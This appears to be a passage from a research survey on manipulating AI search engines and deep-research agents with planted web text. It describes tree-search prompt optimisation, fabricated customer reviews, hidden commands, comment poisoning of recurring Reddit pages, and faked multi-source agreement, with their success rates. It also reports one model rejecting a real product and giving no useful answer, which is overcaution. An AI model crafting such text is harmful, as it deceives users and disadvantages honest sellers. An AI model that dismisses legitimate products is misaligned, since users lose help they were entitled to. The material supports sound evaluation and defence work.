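The researchers tested for this pattern by asking Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four products while varying how many of the pages carried commands. Products with a command did better than those without one, but all of them did worse as more pages carried commands. Claude 3 Opus, run through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when the pages contained several commands. Similarly, when choosing among news plugins, it preferred a neutral one by default, switched to a competitor when only that one attacked,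 and returned to the neutral plugin or chose none when several did.

All the sellers can lose at once because an answer can recommend four products or none. The visibility scores of Aggarwal and colleagues always add up to 100, so they can't show a collective loss. Counting the answers that recommend no products would show both this loss and the harm to users.

Penalties can change the outcome. In the invented table, attacking gains A 15 points if B is honest and 20 if B attacks, so an expected penalty of more than 20 points would make honesty the better choice in both cases. With an expected penalty of 17 points, A would stay honest only as long as B did. Google's spam policy could deter an established shop but hardly a scammer, so anyone competing with a scammer still faces the dilemma.

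### Searching for the wording with queries alone

Nestaas and colleagues wrote their commands by hand. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, automated the writing with a *tree search*, which needs no gradient because it uses only the product's resulting rank.

They collected real manufacturers' pages for 50 kinds of product, with eight products of each kind. A model received all eight pages in random order and wrote recommendations. The first product it named scored 8 points, the next 7, and so on, with 0 for a product it left out. The target was always the product with the lowest average score. The search then went like this:

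1. A second language model writes several candidate texts for the start of the target's page.
2. For each candidate, get two recommendations from the model under attack and average the target's scores.
3. Stop if a candidate averages more than 7, which takes at least one first place and nothing worse than second in the other answer.
4. Otherwise, keep the few best candidates and discard the rest.
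5. Give the second model the history of each survivor, including earlier texts, answers and scores, and have it write several improved versions. Return to step 2.

The surviving candidates and their variants form the branches of the tree. If an attacker kept five candidates and wrote four variants of each, a round would take 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 queries, which a determined shop could run. The texts are readable because a language model writes them.

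| Model under attack | Average points gained | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 57.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 4.13 | 76.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 82.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 95.7% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54.2% |

The last row shows a test of transfer, in which the researchers used texts they had developed on GPT-4 Turbo, put the altered pages online and gave Sonar the addresses. They repeated the text 15 times throughout each page so that Sonar would probably read the text even if it processed the page in pieces.

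Another of their experiments helps to explain why the texts worked. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite each page to describe a different product, which separated the effect of the product's name from that of the page's text. GPT-4 Turbo's rankings depended heavily on the name and very little on the page's content, yet planted text on the same pages moved products by five points. The model was probably treating the planted text as an instruction, since the rest of the content had so little effect. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears.

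To save money, Pfrommer and colleagues used only two answers per candidate, which is a very small sample. A mediocre text can easily score well on both by chance, so the winner needs to be scored again on fresh runs, just as an optimised string does.

### Persuasion without a command

In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used a similar loop to produce arguments instead of commands. In their method, CORE, a language model writes an argument for the target product. CORE adds this draft to the product's listing and compares the resulting ranking with the one the attacker wants. If the two rankings differ too much, a model revises the draft and the loop repeats.

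Each draft either presents step-by-step reasoning that leads to the target product or imitates a customer's review. CORE also includes a string that the researchers optimised on Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how often each kind of text moved a home or kitchen product from last place to first.

| Model | Optimised string | Reasoning | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% |
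| Claude 4 | 34.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% |
| Grok-3 | 30.5% | 77.0% | 78.5% |

Across all 15 product categories, the most effective style put the target first in 80.3% of cases and in the top five in 91.4%. Because the models date from 2024 and 2025, this is the most recent evidence here that persuasion alone can overturn a ranking, but it is much weaker evidence about real searches.

The models did not search. They received ten Amazon listings as structured data, with an instruction to use nothing else. The attacker saw the whole list and could revise the text against the same competitors until it worked. The target also always started last, where its success rate without added text was 0%, because the models largely copied the order of the list. Jin and colleagues describe this bias with a simple formula:

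log Pr(first place) = quality of the content − λ × position in the list + constant

The value of λ sets how fast the chances fall from one position to the next. At the researchers' example value of λ = 0.3, the tenth product has e^(−0.3 × 9), or about 7%, of the chance that an equally good product has in first position. Starting from last place leaves the most room for improvement, and the results don't show how much the same text would help a product that started fourth. They also don't separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of having a much longer listing than the other products.

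That may be why even the strings succeeded about a third of the time, whereas the strings that Xing and colleagues moved from Llama-3.1 to GPT-5.1 showed no clear effect. If a model is mostly copying a list, almost anything unusual about one entry might disturb the order.

Position still mattered when competitors also used CORE. In a test with three products, each carrying a different kind of text, the product with the review came first in 71–75% of runs when it started at the top of the list. When it started third, this fell to as little as 26.5%. An attacker with a persuasive page would still benefit from ordinary search optimisation.

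The reviews are fabricated by design, because the generator is instructed to write as if it had bought the product and compared it with others. One printed example claims six months of testing and disparages several real brands by name. The reviews are hard to recognize as manipulation only because they imitate a customer. Twenty people judged 18.4% of the review texts to be manipulated, compared with 12.0% of the unaltered listings and 62.1% of the reasoning texts. The project's page at the University of Illinois links to TopCited.AI, a commercial GEO platform built from the laboratory's work.

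### Choosing which texts to test

The experiments above often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model. An evaluator can separate the causes by testing several versions of the same product's page.

| Version of the page | What a rise in rank would suggest |
|---|---|
| Neutral text of the same length added | The model favours longer entries |
| The same facts, better organised | The system is working as intended |
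| The likely question and a direct answer to it added | The model rewards relevance |
| Unsupported praise or an invented review added | The model accepts claims without evidence |
| A visible command added | The model obeys text from strangers |
| The same command hidden | The system also extracts text that visitors can't see |

If the commands work but the unsupported praise and invented reviews do not, the operator can concentrate on separating instructions from data.

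The target product should start in the middle of the list in some runs and at the bottom in others, among both well-known and unknown competitors. GPT-4 Turbo relies on product names, which suggests that testing only with invented brands could overstate what ordinary rewriting achieves. The evaluator should record every product in the answer to show when an attack works by removing a rival. After testing one attacker, the evaluator can add commands or fake reviews to more pages and see whether the system still gives a useful recommendation.

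Researchers should test fake reviews and accusations against real companies only in a private copy of the system. Nestaas and colleagues set a good example for tests on a live search engine by using invented products on their own domain and requests that ordinary users are unlikely to make.

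## Measuring the effect so that results can be compared

The researchers in the last three sections each measured the effect differently. Aggarwal and colleagues measured a page's share of the words in an answer, Pfrommer and colleagues gave points for rank, and Jin and colleagues counted how often the last product in a list became the first. They also used different models, prompts and products. Their results therefore don't show which kind of planted text is strongest, or whether a new system resists it better than an old one.

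### A shared procedure

Nimase and colleagues built GEO-BENCH to remove these differences. Their procedure suits any test in which a model ranks a list of products or pages:

1. Write one ranking prompt and use it for every method and every model.
2. Let every item in every list take a turn as the target, and edit only that item's description.
3. Shuffle the list into ten random orders, have the model rank the unedited list in each, and take the target's median rank.
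4. Have the model rank the edited list in the same ten orders, and take the median again.
5. Repeat with several models.

Step 2 prevents researchers from picking targets that are easy to move, such as products that start last. The comparison between steps 3 and 4 is *paired*, so any advantage the target gets from its position in a clean list is also present in the matching edited list and cancels out.

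Nimase and colleagues also set the models to always choose the most likely token, which removes most of the randomness. Public chatbots rarely offer that setting, so a test on one needs several runs of each version. Martinez recommends adding a placebo, an edit of similar length that should have no effect, but GEO-BENCH doesn't include one.

### Normalised rank gain

The main measure is *normalised rank gain*:

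normalised rank gain = (rank before − rank after) ÷ (number of items − 1)

A product that rises from 8th to 3rd in a list of ten gains 5 of a possible 9 places, for a score of 0.56. The same rise in a list of 20 would score 5/19, or 0.26. A move from last to first scores 1, no change scores 0, and a fall scores below 0.

Average gains look small because a product in second place can gain only 1/9 and one in first place can gain nothing. When each of the ten products is the target once, the average starting rank is 5.5, so even an attack that always moved its target to first place would average only about 0.5.

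A move from tenth to ninth also counts the same in this measure as a move from second to first, although a seller would much prefer to move into first place. Nimase and colleagues therefore also report how often the target ends up first, and how often an edit moves it there from a lower place. The second figure measures promotion better, because 9% of targets were first without any edit.

### Fifteen methods on the same products

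GEO-BENCH has 729 targets in 83 lists of seven to ten items, taken from five existing collections. The 15 methods are three kinds of optimised string, two kinds of persuasive text added to a description, and ten styles of rewriting. Four language models ranked the items. The table shows some of the methods, with results for the main model and the one hardest to influence.

| Method | What the attacker uses | Gain on Llama-3.1-8B | Targets moved to first place | Gain on GPT-4o-mini |
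|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG string (30 targets only) | Model's weights | 0.013 | 0% | −0.002 |
| RAF string | Model's weights | 0.026 | 6% | 0.013 |
| StealthRank string | Model's weights | 0.031 | 10% | 0.034 |
| Persuasive text, written once | Nothing | 0.053 | 7% | 0.053 |
| Authoritative rewriting | Nothing | 0.083 | 9% | 0.048 |
| Added quotations | Nothing | 0.105 | 15% | 0.071 |
| All rewriting styles combined | Nothing | 0.125 | 22% | 0.082 |
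| Tree search | Queries to the model | 0.179 | 24% | 0.096 |

In a list of ten on Llama-3.1, tree search gained about 1.6 places, the best rewriting about 1.1, and the strings less than a third of a place. Tree search's lead over the best rewriting was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods compared, and the two were practically tied on GPT-4o-mini.

The methods ranked similarly on all four models, but the size of their gains varied. The combined rewriting gained 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini and 0.279 on Mistral-7B. A result from one model can therefore suggest which attacks to try on another, but not how well they will work.

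Nimase and colleagues conclude that more access does not produce a stronger attack when the attacker doesn't know the system's prompt. The comparison with rewriting supports this, because neither the rewriter nor the string-optimisation algorithms were given the ranking prompt. The comparison with tree search is less fair because tree search tested each draft on the real prompt. Its advantage may come mostly from that feedback rather than from the kind of text it writes. Nobody tested this by optimising a string on the deployed prompt.

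The figure for the GCG string is especially weak evidence. The released program produced valid strings for only one collection, with 30 targets, and no method gained more than 0.063 there. Tree search gained 0.05 on those targets, so most of the gap between 0.013 and 0.179 comes from comparing different products. The GCG search also ran for 500 rounds, a quarter as many as in the original coffee-machine experiment.

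Tree search looks much weaker here than in the work of Pfrommer and colleagues. Its gain of 0.179 is roughly 36% of the maximum of about 0.5, compared with 54–96% of the possible gain in their work. One reason may be that Nimase and colleagues told the attacking model to write at most 60 words of natural product copy with no instructions to the AI. None of the 15 methods is designed to plant a command, so GEO-BENCH can't be used to compare hidden instructions with persuasion.

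The ranking models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Three have 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4o-mini, dates from 2024. Gains may be smaller on current models, as they were on GPT-4o-mini, but the benchmark provides no evidence about this.

The averaging method can also change the result. Nimase and colleagues gave the five collections equal weight, which makes RAF's average gain 0.026. If every target counts equally, the average is 0.097. The two differ because RAF gained 0.18 on the largest collection, which has 399 of the 729 targets, but lowered targets in two others. Reporting only one average could make RAF look almost useless or fairly strong.

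### Why the same texts got two scores

To measure the effect of the test program itself, Nimase and colleagues scored finished StealthRank texts twice on Llama-3.1, once with StealthRank's own program and once with the common procedure. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's program and 0.05 with the common procedure. On three product lists released by Kumar and Lakkaraju, the average gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

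The two programs differ in at least four ways. StealthRank's program surrounds the prompt with markers meant for Llama-2, an older model. It also lists the products in a different format and words the shopper's question differently. Unlike StealthRank's program, the common procedure takes the median over ten product orders. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences one at a time, so the cause of the drop is uncertain.

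The most likely explanation is that the algorithm had fitted the strings to the exact context in which it found them. The wrong markers are probably not the main problem. When the researchers repeated the search with the correct markers but otherwise kept StealthRank's own prompt, the new strings gained only 0.031 under the common procedure.

Both scores can be useful if the report explains what each one measures. The 0.25 is closer to what an attacker could achieve if they knew the system's prompt and product format, and the 0.05 is closer to what they could achieve by guessing them.

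Retesting still matters for texts found by tree search, though less so. The search scored each draft on only two orderings of the products. With the default attacking model, 78% of the targets that reached first place during the search were still first over ten new orderings.

### Ordinary rewriting and competing sellers

Rewriting looks moderately effective on GEO-BENCH, but an earlier benchmark, *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), found almost no effect. It tested rewriting on more than 1,900 questions and 16,000 documents across six domains. Three domains involved recommending products, games or books, and three involved answering questions from web pages, news and debates. The benchmark measured how many places earlier the model cited a document after it was rewritten.

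On GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain gave a statistically significant improvement. (Puerto and colleagues count nine methods, although their results list ten.) Adding a summary for language models at the top moved retail products up by 0.36 places, the largest improvement, and video games up by 0.24. A combination of rewriting styles moved retail products up by 0.18. No method helped significantly with question answering, and none helped on Claude 3.5 Haiku, where every edit worsened the average rank of retail products.

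Individual positions can change a lot even when the average change is near zero. The added summary left 61.0% of retail products where they were, raised 26.2% and lowered 12.8%. A seller who tried it on one product could easily see an impressive rise or a fall. The other edits may also have an effect, even though their results weren't statistically significant. More fluent text moved sources in debates up by an average of 0.32 places, but the test used only 142 questions and the results varied widely.

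Position in the context had a much larger effect. Putting a retail product first in the list given to the model moved it up 2.77 places in the answer. A seller may therefore gain more from a better search ranking than from any of these edits.

The larger effect in GEO-BENCH is harder to explain. GPT-4o-mini did both the rewriting and the ranking in each study, yet the combined rewriting gained 0.082 in GEO-BENCH, or about 0.7 places in a list of ten, compared with 0.18 places for retail products in C-SEO Bench. The questions may be part of the reason. C-SEO Bench used real Amazon searches for retail, so the model could compare products with a specific request. In GEO-BENCH the shopper asks only for "a blender" or even "a product", so confident wording may have more influence on the order. Many of GEO-BENCH's descriptions are also shortened, so a rewrite changes more of what the model reads.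 These are guesses, but they suggest testing with detailed questions and full-length pages.

Puerto and colleagues also varied how many sellers used the same method. The average gain shrank as more sellers used it and approached zero when all of them did. As with the visibility scores of Aggarwal and colleagues, one item can rise only if another falls. Any description of a method's value must therefore include how many competitors are using it. For example, a marketing firm could demonstrate a real gain for its first client and then erode that gain by selling the method to the client's competitors.

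The benchmark tests only the kind of rewriting that honest publishers might use, not commands, optimised strings or fake reviews. Its mostly negative result therefore doesn't show that those other methods are ineffective.

### Letting the page drop out of the search

Both benchmarks give the model a fixed list, so an edited page can never disappear from it. *SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reran the search after each edit, so the page could drop out. For each of 2,700 questions, BM25 retrieved 100 passages, a second model ranked them, and the top ten went to GPT-5-mini, which wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then picked a random page from those that had reached GPT-5-mini, had a language model rewrite it without access to the question, put it back in the collection, and ran the same question again.

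The table shows averages over ten rewriting methods, except in the last row. "Page data" means the title, description, headings and machine-readable labels.

| What they rewrote | In the top 20 retrieved | In the top 10 after ranking | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Page data | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Body text, with AutoGEO only | 37% | 58% | 39% |

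AutoGEO, which had outperformed other methods on fixed lists, did worst here. Its long rewrites made the words that BM25 matches a smaller share of the text. Other methods replaced common words with rare ones, in one case changing "eating" to "alimentary routines", a phrase few people search for.

Rewriting may also help a page that survives the earlier stages. After the edit, 84% of pages remained in the top ten and 47% of all pages were cited. Only pages in the top ten can be cited, so about 56% of the remaining pages were cited, compared with 50% before the edit. However, the pages that stayed in the top ten were probably better matches to begin with, so the rewriting may not have caused the increase.

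The 100% in the first row reflects a weakness in the design. All the targets started in the top ten, so the figure could only fall, and a page that rose from eleventh place to tenth would not appear in the results. The targets were also in the top ten partly because their existing words happened to suit the question, so even a harmless edit would push some of them out. 5.8% of targets slipped just one place, from tenth to eleventh. A placebo edit would show how much of the loss comes from changing the text at all, and a fairer sample would include pages just below the cutoff.

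The losses in retrieval depend heavily on the retriever. With an embedding-based retriever, body rewriting lowered the share of pages in the top 20 only from 68% to 66%, and AutoGEO did no worse than the average. Citations fell more when Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the answers, from 77% to 68%, so the fall did not depend on GPT-5-mini. In the shopping domain, all ten methods made citations less likely.

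Tests of planted text should record whether the retriever found the page, whether the page reached the model, and whether the model used it. A single final number doesn't show whether the model resisted the text or the retriever never found it.

### How much answers change without an attack

A public AI search system gives different answers to the same question even when nobody has planted adversarial text. Schulte and colleagues measured this with *Jaccard similarity*, the number of sources that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. If two answers each cite five sources and share three, their similarity is 3/7, or 0.43.

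When they repeated prompts within 24 hours, the average for sources was between 0.32 and 0.43, depending on the subject. It was about the same from one day to the next, which suggests that most of the variation comes from the systems and little from changes on the web. Brands were somewhat more stable than sources in most subjects, with averages between 0.33 and 0.48 within a day.

*Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) found a similar level of variation. Sielinski, who works for the AI-visibility company IQRush, sent 200 queries on each of three shopping topics to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT every day for nine days. The median overlap in cited websites was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33–0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. Citations still varied when Sielinski repeated one topic's queries every ten minutes, too quickly for many pages to have changed.

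The two studies disagree about which system is most stable. Schulte and colleagues found the highest overlap in Gemini, at 0.51, and an overlap of 0.28 in Perplexity. The reversal may be due to how the answers were collected. Schulte and colleagues used the web interfaces in Switzerland, in German, while Sielinski collected at least some answers through developer interfaces. A tester therefore has to measure the variation in the exact product under test.

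The differences grow over longer periods. Martinez reports that Kirsten and colleagues (2026) compared results two months apart and found that Google's AI Overviews shared 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results. Kirsten and colleagues also repeated runs with the *temperature*, the setting that controls randomness in the model's choice of words, at zero. This doesn't freeze the search index or the retrieval, and between 9% and 28% of the systems' decisions still changed.

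Screenshots taken before and after an edit are almost worthless as evidence of its effect, because most of the sources would probably have changed anyway. On a live system, it is better to invent two similar products, publish an edited page about one and an unedited page about the other, and ask the chatbot about both over the same period, as Nestaas and colleagues did with cameras.

The count has to include runs in which the chatbot doesn't search. Suppose a chatbot searches in four of ten runs and cites the planted page in three of those four. The page appears in 75% of the answers that used a search but only 30% of all answers. The 75% measures how easily the system is steered once it searches, and the 30% measures how often users would be affected. More than half of the ChatGPT runs that Schulte and colleagues collected had no citations, so leaving such runs out could more than double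 the apparent effect.

### How many runs a test needs

Schulte and colleagues recommend at least seven runs per prompt to estimate how often a brand appears, and eight for sources. With that many, they calculate a *standard error*, the typical size of the error due to chance, of less than 10 percentage points. Their estimate comes from at most ten runs per prompt, and it is too optimistic for a brand that appears about half the time. For independent runs, the standard error is

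standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the true rate and n the number of runs. With p at 0.5 and seven runs, it is 0.19, and the usual 95% interval extends about 37 points in each direction. Getting it down to 0.10 takes 25 runs. The lower figure from Schulte and colleagues is probably an average over many brands, most of which appear in nearly every answer or hardly any.

Comparing a clean page with an edited one takes more, because both rates are uncertain. The standard formula for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% significance level, is

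runs of each version ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the planted text.

| Recommended, clean page | Recommended, planted text | Runs of each version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | about 20 |
| 20% | 40% | about 80 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |

Seven or eight runs are thus enough only for a first look or a very large effect.

The runs should cover many questions. The average overlap was above 0.8 for some of Schulte and colleagues' prompts and below 0.2 for others, so 80 runs of one question could give a precise answer that might not apply to other questions. Twenty questions with four runs each would be more informative. Martinez suggests using three to five wordings of each question and testing on more than one date.

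Repeated runs of one question tend to give similar results, so treating all 80 runs as independent would make the result look too certain. Nimase and colleagues handled a similar problem with *bootstrapping*, which means recalculating the average on thousands of random resamples of the data. They resampled whole lists because products in the same list share their competitors. A tester can likewise resample whole questions, keeping all the runs of each question together.

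Even large samples leave considerable uncertainty. In one of Sielinski's samples of about 200 answers on running gear, Tom's Guide received 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations and Runner's World 6.0%. The 95% intervals overlap (5.5–12.5% and 4.0–8.0%), so Tom's Guide might not be ahead.

Martinez advises running a small pilot to estimate the variation, then continuing until the interval is narrow enough for the decision. The tester should choose that width in advance. Someone who checks after every run and stops as soon as the planted text seems to work will too often report an effect that is due to chance.

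## Testing a complete search agent

Most tests so far involve one search, one list of candidates and one answer. A search agent repeats that cycle many times and bases each new query partly on what it has just read. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 34 studies and identified three assumptions common in experiments on closed document collections: the attacker knows the query, has access to the retriever and has to get through only one search. None of these holds for an agent on the open web, which may run hundreds of searches for a single report.

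Repeated searching can hurt or help the attacker. A planted page that comes up once has to compete with dozens of honest ones. But if it changes what the agent looks for next, it can lead the agent to more of the attacker's pages. Luo and colleagues describe KidnapRAG, an attack that uses three kinds of document. The first attracts the initial search, the second prompts the agent to reword its query, and the third supplies the false evidence. The third document only has to match the reworded query, not the user's question.

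The paper's own attack, *agenda seeding*, also targets the agent's plan. The planted text only introduces an invented measure for comparing products and contains no command. In 3,520 research runs in an offline sandbox, the attacker's product became the top pick in 16–28% of reports. Ordinary GEO and injected commands had almost no effect under the same budget, so an evaluator who tried only those two methods would have concluded that the agents were safe.

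### Adding a sentence to a page the agent already reads

A search agent often finds the same pages even when its queries vary. Zhang and colleagues designed an attack that exploits this overlap, called WARP (Web Agent Retrieval Poisoning). They tested three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all of which used Google results and wrote reports with GPT-4o-mini. The agents received 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling an internet contract or finding a Mexican restaurant near Austin. Most questions within a topic were rewordings of one another.

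Between 17% and 23% of the pages retrieved came from sites with user-written content, especially Reddit. For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had such a page that came up for two or more questions. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 versions of a question comparing two vacuum cleaners. Weight-loss supplements were an exception, with at most one recurring page per agent. An attacker can find recurring pages by running related searches, without predicting the agent's exact queries.

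The researchers then simulated a comment on the page that came up most often for each topic. Their program sat between the agent and the search engine. Whenever the search engine returned the chosen page, the program added about 13 words to the extract to promote an invented product or business. Nothing changed on the real web, and the attack had no effect if the page didn't come up.

A report named the invented product only after exposure, so the overall rate is a product of two factors:

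Pr(named) = Pr(exposed) × Pr(named | exposed)

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307.

| Agent | Exposed | Page cited, given exposure | Product named, given exposure | Product named, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 100% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 72.5% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 60.0% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

Co-STORM is the most vulnerable once it retrieves the planted text, because it adds every extract to its notes. But STORM named the product in more of its reports because it retrieved the planted text more often, collecting about 28 pages per question compared with Co-STORM's 12 or 13. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to each section of its report, which filters out some planted text.

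According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of the generated reports cite the attacker's content, but the introduction gives the same range as the share of reports that mention the product after the search engine has returned the altered extract. The results table supports the introduction. Across all runs, 22–37% of reports named the product and 34–61% cited the altered page. The survey by Luo and colleagues repeats the abstract's incorrect version.

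The 13-word test also favours the attacker in one respect. A search extract has only about 25 words, and the search engine might take them from a different part of the thread. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The planted text made up only 0.5–4% of what the agents retrieved. After exposure, Co-STORM still named the product in 52.5% of reports, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%. Across all runs, the rates were 18.8%, 30.7% and 18.3%. (The abstract calls the 30–53% range a citation rate too, but it is again the share of exposed reports that named the product.)

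Agents exposed to the short text recommended an invented roadside-assistance company in 45–100% of reports, but an invented cryptocurrency in only 0–30%. The researchers suggest that a new towing service fits naturally into a discussion of alternatives, while an unknown currency draws more scrutiny from the model.

A further test shows how much the choice of questions matters. After an early draft of the paper appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognised that people were already trying such attacks there and changed their moderation practices. The researchers then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements. The planted extract was written as if by a user who had switched to an invented compound and felt much better. It reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10%) mentioned the compound.

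After exposure, the rate was 46.5%, close to the 50.6% on the original topics, so nearly all of the drop from 30.7% to 10% came from less frequent exposure. The supplement questions were more varied, so each page came up for fewer of them. The figures for the original 11 topics mainly describe an attacker who wants to influence many wordings of one question. GPT-4o-mini was also shown 80% of the questions when it wrote the planted text for those topics, so the text matched the questions more closely than a real attacker could count on.

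### What is known about commercial products

Zhang and colleagues did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant posting false claims on real websites. Instead, they gave the same 176 questions to Google's and OpenAI's deep-research products and counted the citations. Of Gemini's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to user-written pages. Gemini cited one of these pages, a YouTube video about cancelling an internet contract, for 19 questions. Only 3 of the 748 citations from OpenAI's product (0.4%) were to user-written pages.

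Neither percentage measures how vulnerable an agent is to manipulation. Gemini's citations show that a commenter's text could reach some of its reports, but not how often Gemini would repeat an invented recommendation. OpenAI's agent may rarely retrieve user-written pages, or it may read them and cite other sources.

None of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues reviewed poisoned a commercial deep-research product from end to end. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest real case, a Chinese television investigation of chatbots in March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top choices. This shows that an attack can work from end to end on live products, but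 a single case can't establish how often such attacks succeed.

### What persuades an agent once the pages arrive

WARP used one short piece of promotional text per topic. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a test called SearchGEO to compare several kinds of text. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already got pages containing the text into the search results, and they measured whether the agent recommended an invented product or service.

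The test covered 13 models and 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. Each model answered each question once with clean search results and six times with planted text, which made 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. The planted text replaced either the first or the first three of ten search results. Models could search again, and related follow-up queries could also return planted pages. A recommendation counted as a success for the attacker even if it came with a general warning, such as advice to see a doctor. No model recommended an attacker's product in the clean runs.

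There were five attack modes. One hid text in a page's code, either a command or a piece of false evidence.

| Planted text | Average of 13 models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden command | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false evidence | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.2% |
| False claim in the search extract only | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
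| One source with faked authority | 14.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 22.7% | 27.3% |
| Three sources that seem to agree independently | 24.8% | 0.0% | 27.3% | 34.1% | 72.7% |
| Three sources linked by citations | 37.2% | 0.0% | 29.5% | 61.4% | 65.9% |
| All attacks | 13.4% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 20.1% | 31.4% |

Hidden commands almost never worked. On Gemini 3 Flash, false evidence in the same hidden places worked eight times as often, so hiding the text did not cause most of the commands' failures. The hidden commands that Nestaas and colleagues used against Bing in 2024 were much more effective. Developers have since trained models to resist commands in web pages, so an evaluator who tests only commands could judge a system safe even though false evidence easily deceives it.

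The overall rate depends on the mix of attacks. The attacks in three of the six rows barely affect most models and lower the average. Gemini 3 Flash's overall rate is 31.4%, but its rate for faked agreement is 72.7%, and an attacker would choose the method that works. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall rate is more informative because it is 0.0% in every row, although some failed attacks still shifted answers towards the attacker's claim.

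A model's developer is a poor guide to how well the model resists these attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 comes from the same company as Claude Sonnet 4.6 but recommended the attacker's product in 33 of 264 attacks. An operator who switches to a cheaper model should repeat the test. Results also varied by topic. Across all models, linked citations succeeded in 65.7% of cases on consumer technology and 18.2% on finance.

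Chen and colleagues also tested Gemini 3 Flash with different numbers of sources. With faked agreement, the success rate rose from 39% with one source to 55% with two and 77% with three. Adding copies of the same source made almost no difference. The model seems to have treated three kinds of website as independent sources, even though one attacker had written them all.

The position of the three sources among the ten results had no statistically significant effect. The success rate was 77% at the top, 64% in the middle and 77% at the bottom. With about 44 cases for each position, the test could easily miss a moderate effect. Position mattered a great deal in the experiments where a model ranked a fixed list of products.

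### Rejecting products that exist

An agent that rejects every unfamiliar product would get a perfect score in the table above, so Chen and colleagues also tested for *false rejection*, where an agent dismisses something real as fake or unsafe. They wrote ten questions about which *skill*, or add-on, to install in OpenClaw, a real AI assistant program, for tasks such as booking travel. They gave these questions to two of the models that had resisted almost every attack.

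| Test with OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Clean results: denied that OpenClaw or its skills were genuine or safe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Clean results: gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three fake sources: recommended an invented skill | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

GPT-5.4-mini had recommended the attacker's product in only 0.8% of the main attacks, but here it accepted every invented skill and gave the command to install each one. On similar questions about three assistant programs, including OpenClaw, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

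This may be because the models had resisted the main attacks in different ways. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, which suggests that it relied mostly on its training. Its training data probably covered the established password managers but few add-ons for a new program, so for the add-ons it had little information to weigh against the planted pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched 2.3 times on average and often flagged the planted pages as possibly coordinated, then answered from the remaining ones. That method also works for unfamiliar products, but it can produce false alarms.

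Claude no longer wrongly rejected the skill when Chen and colleagues lowered the stakes of four tasks by having the skill only read information, such as listing flight prices instead of booking a flight. It still gave no useful answer in three of the four cases. In a separate check, Claude rejected none of eight ordinary developer tools. These samples are enough to show that the error exists, but too small to show how common it is.

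### Combining exposure with newer models

WARP measured how often a planted text reaches the agent, but it used a model from 2024. SearchGEO used models from 2025 and 2026, but it guaranteed that the first search would return the planted pages. Its percentages therefore correspond to the second factor in the WARP equation, not to the final result.

Multiplying figures from the two gives a rough idea of the combined effect. Gemini 3 Flash accepted a single planted source 39% of the time. With Co-STORM's exposure on reworded questions, the overall rate would be 0.606 × 0.39, or about 24%. With the exposure on the varied supplement questions, it would be 0.215 × 0.39, or about 8%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, both rates would be zero. The calculation treats a comment on an old Reddit thread as if it were as visible and convincing as a whole page, so the true figures could be quite different.

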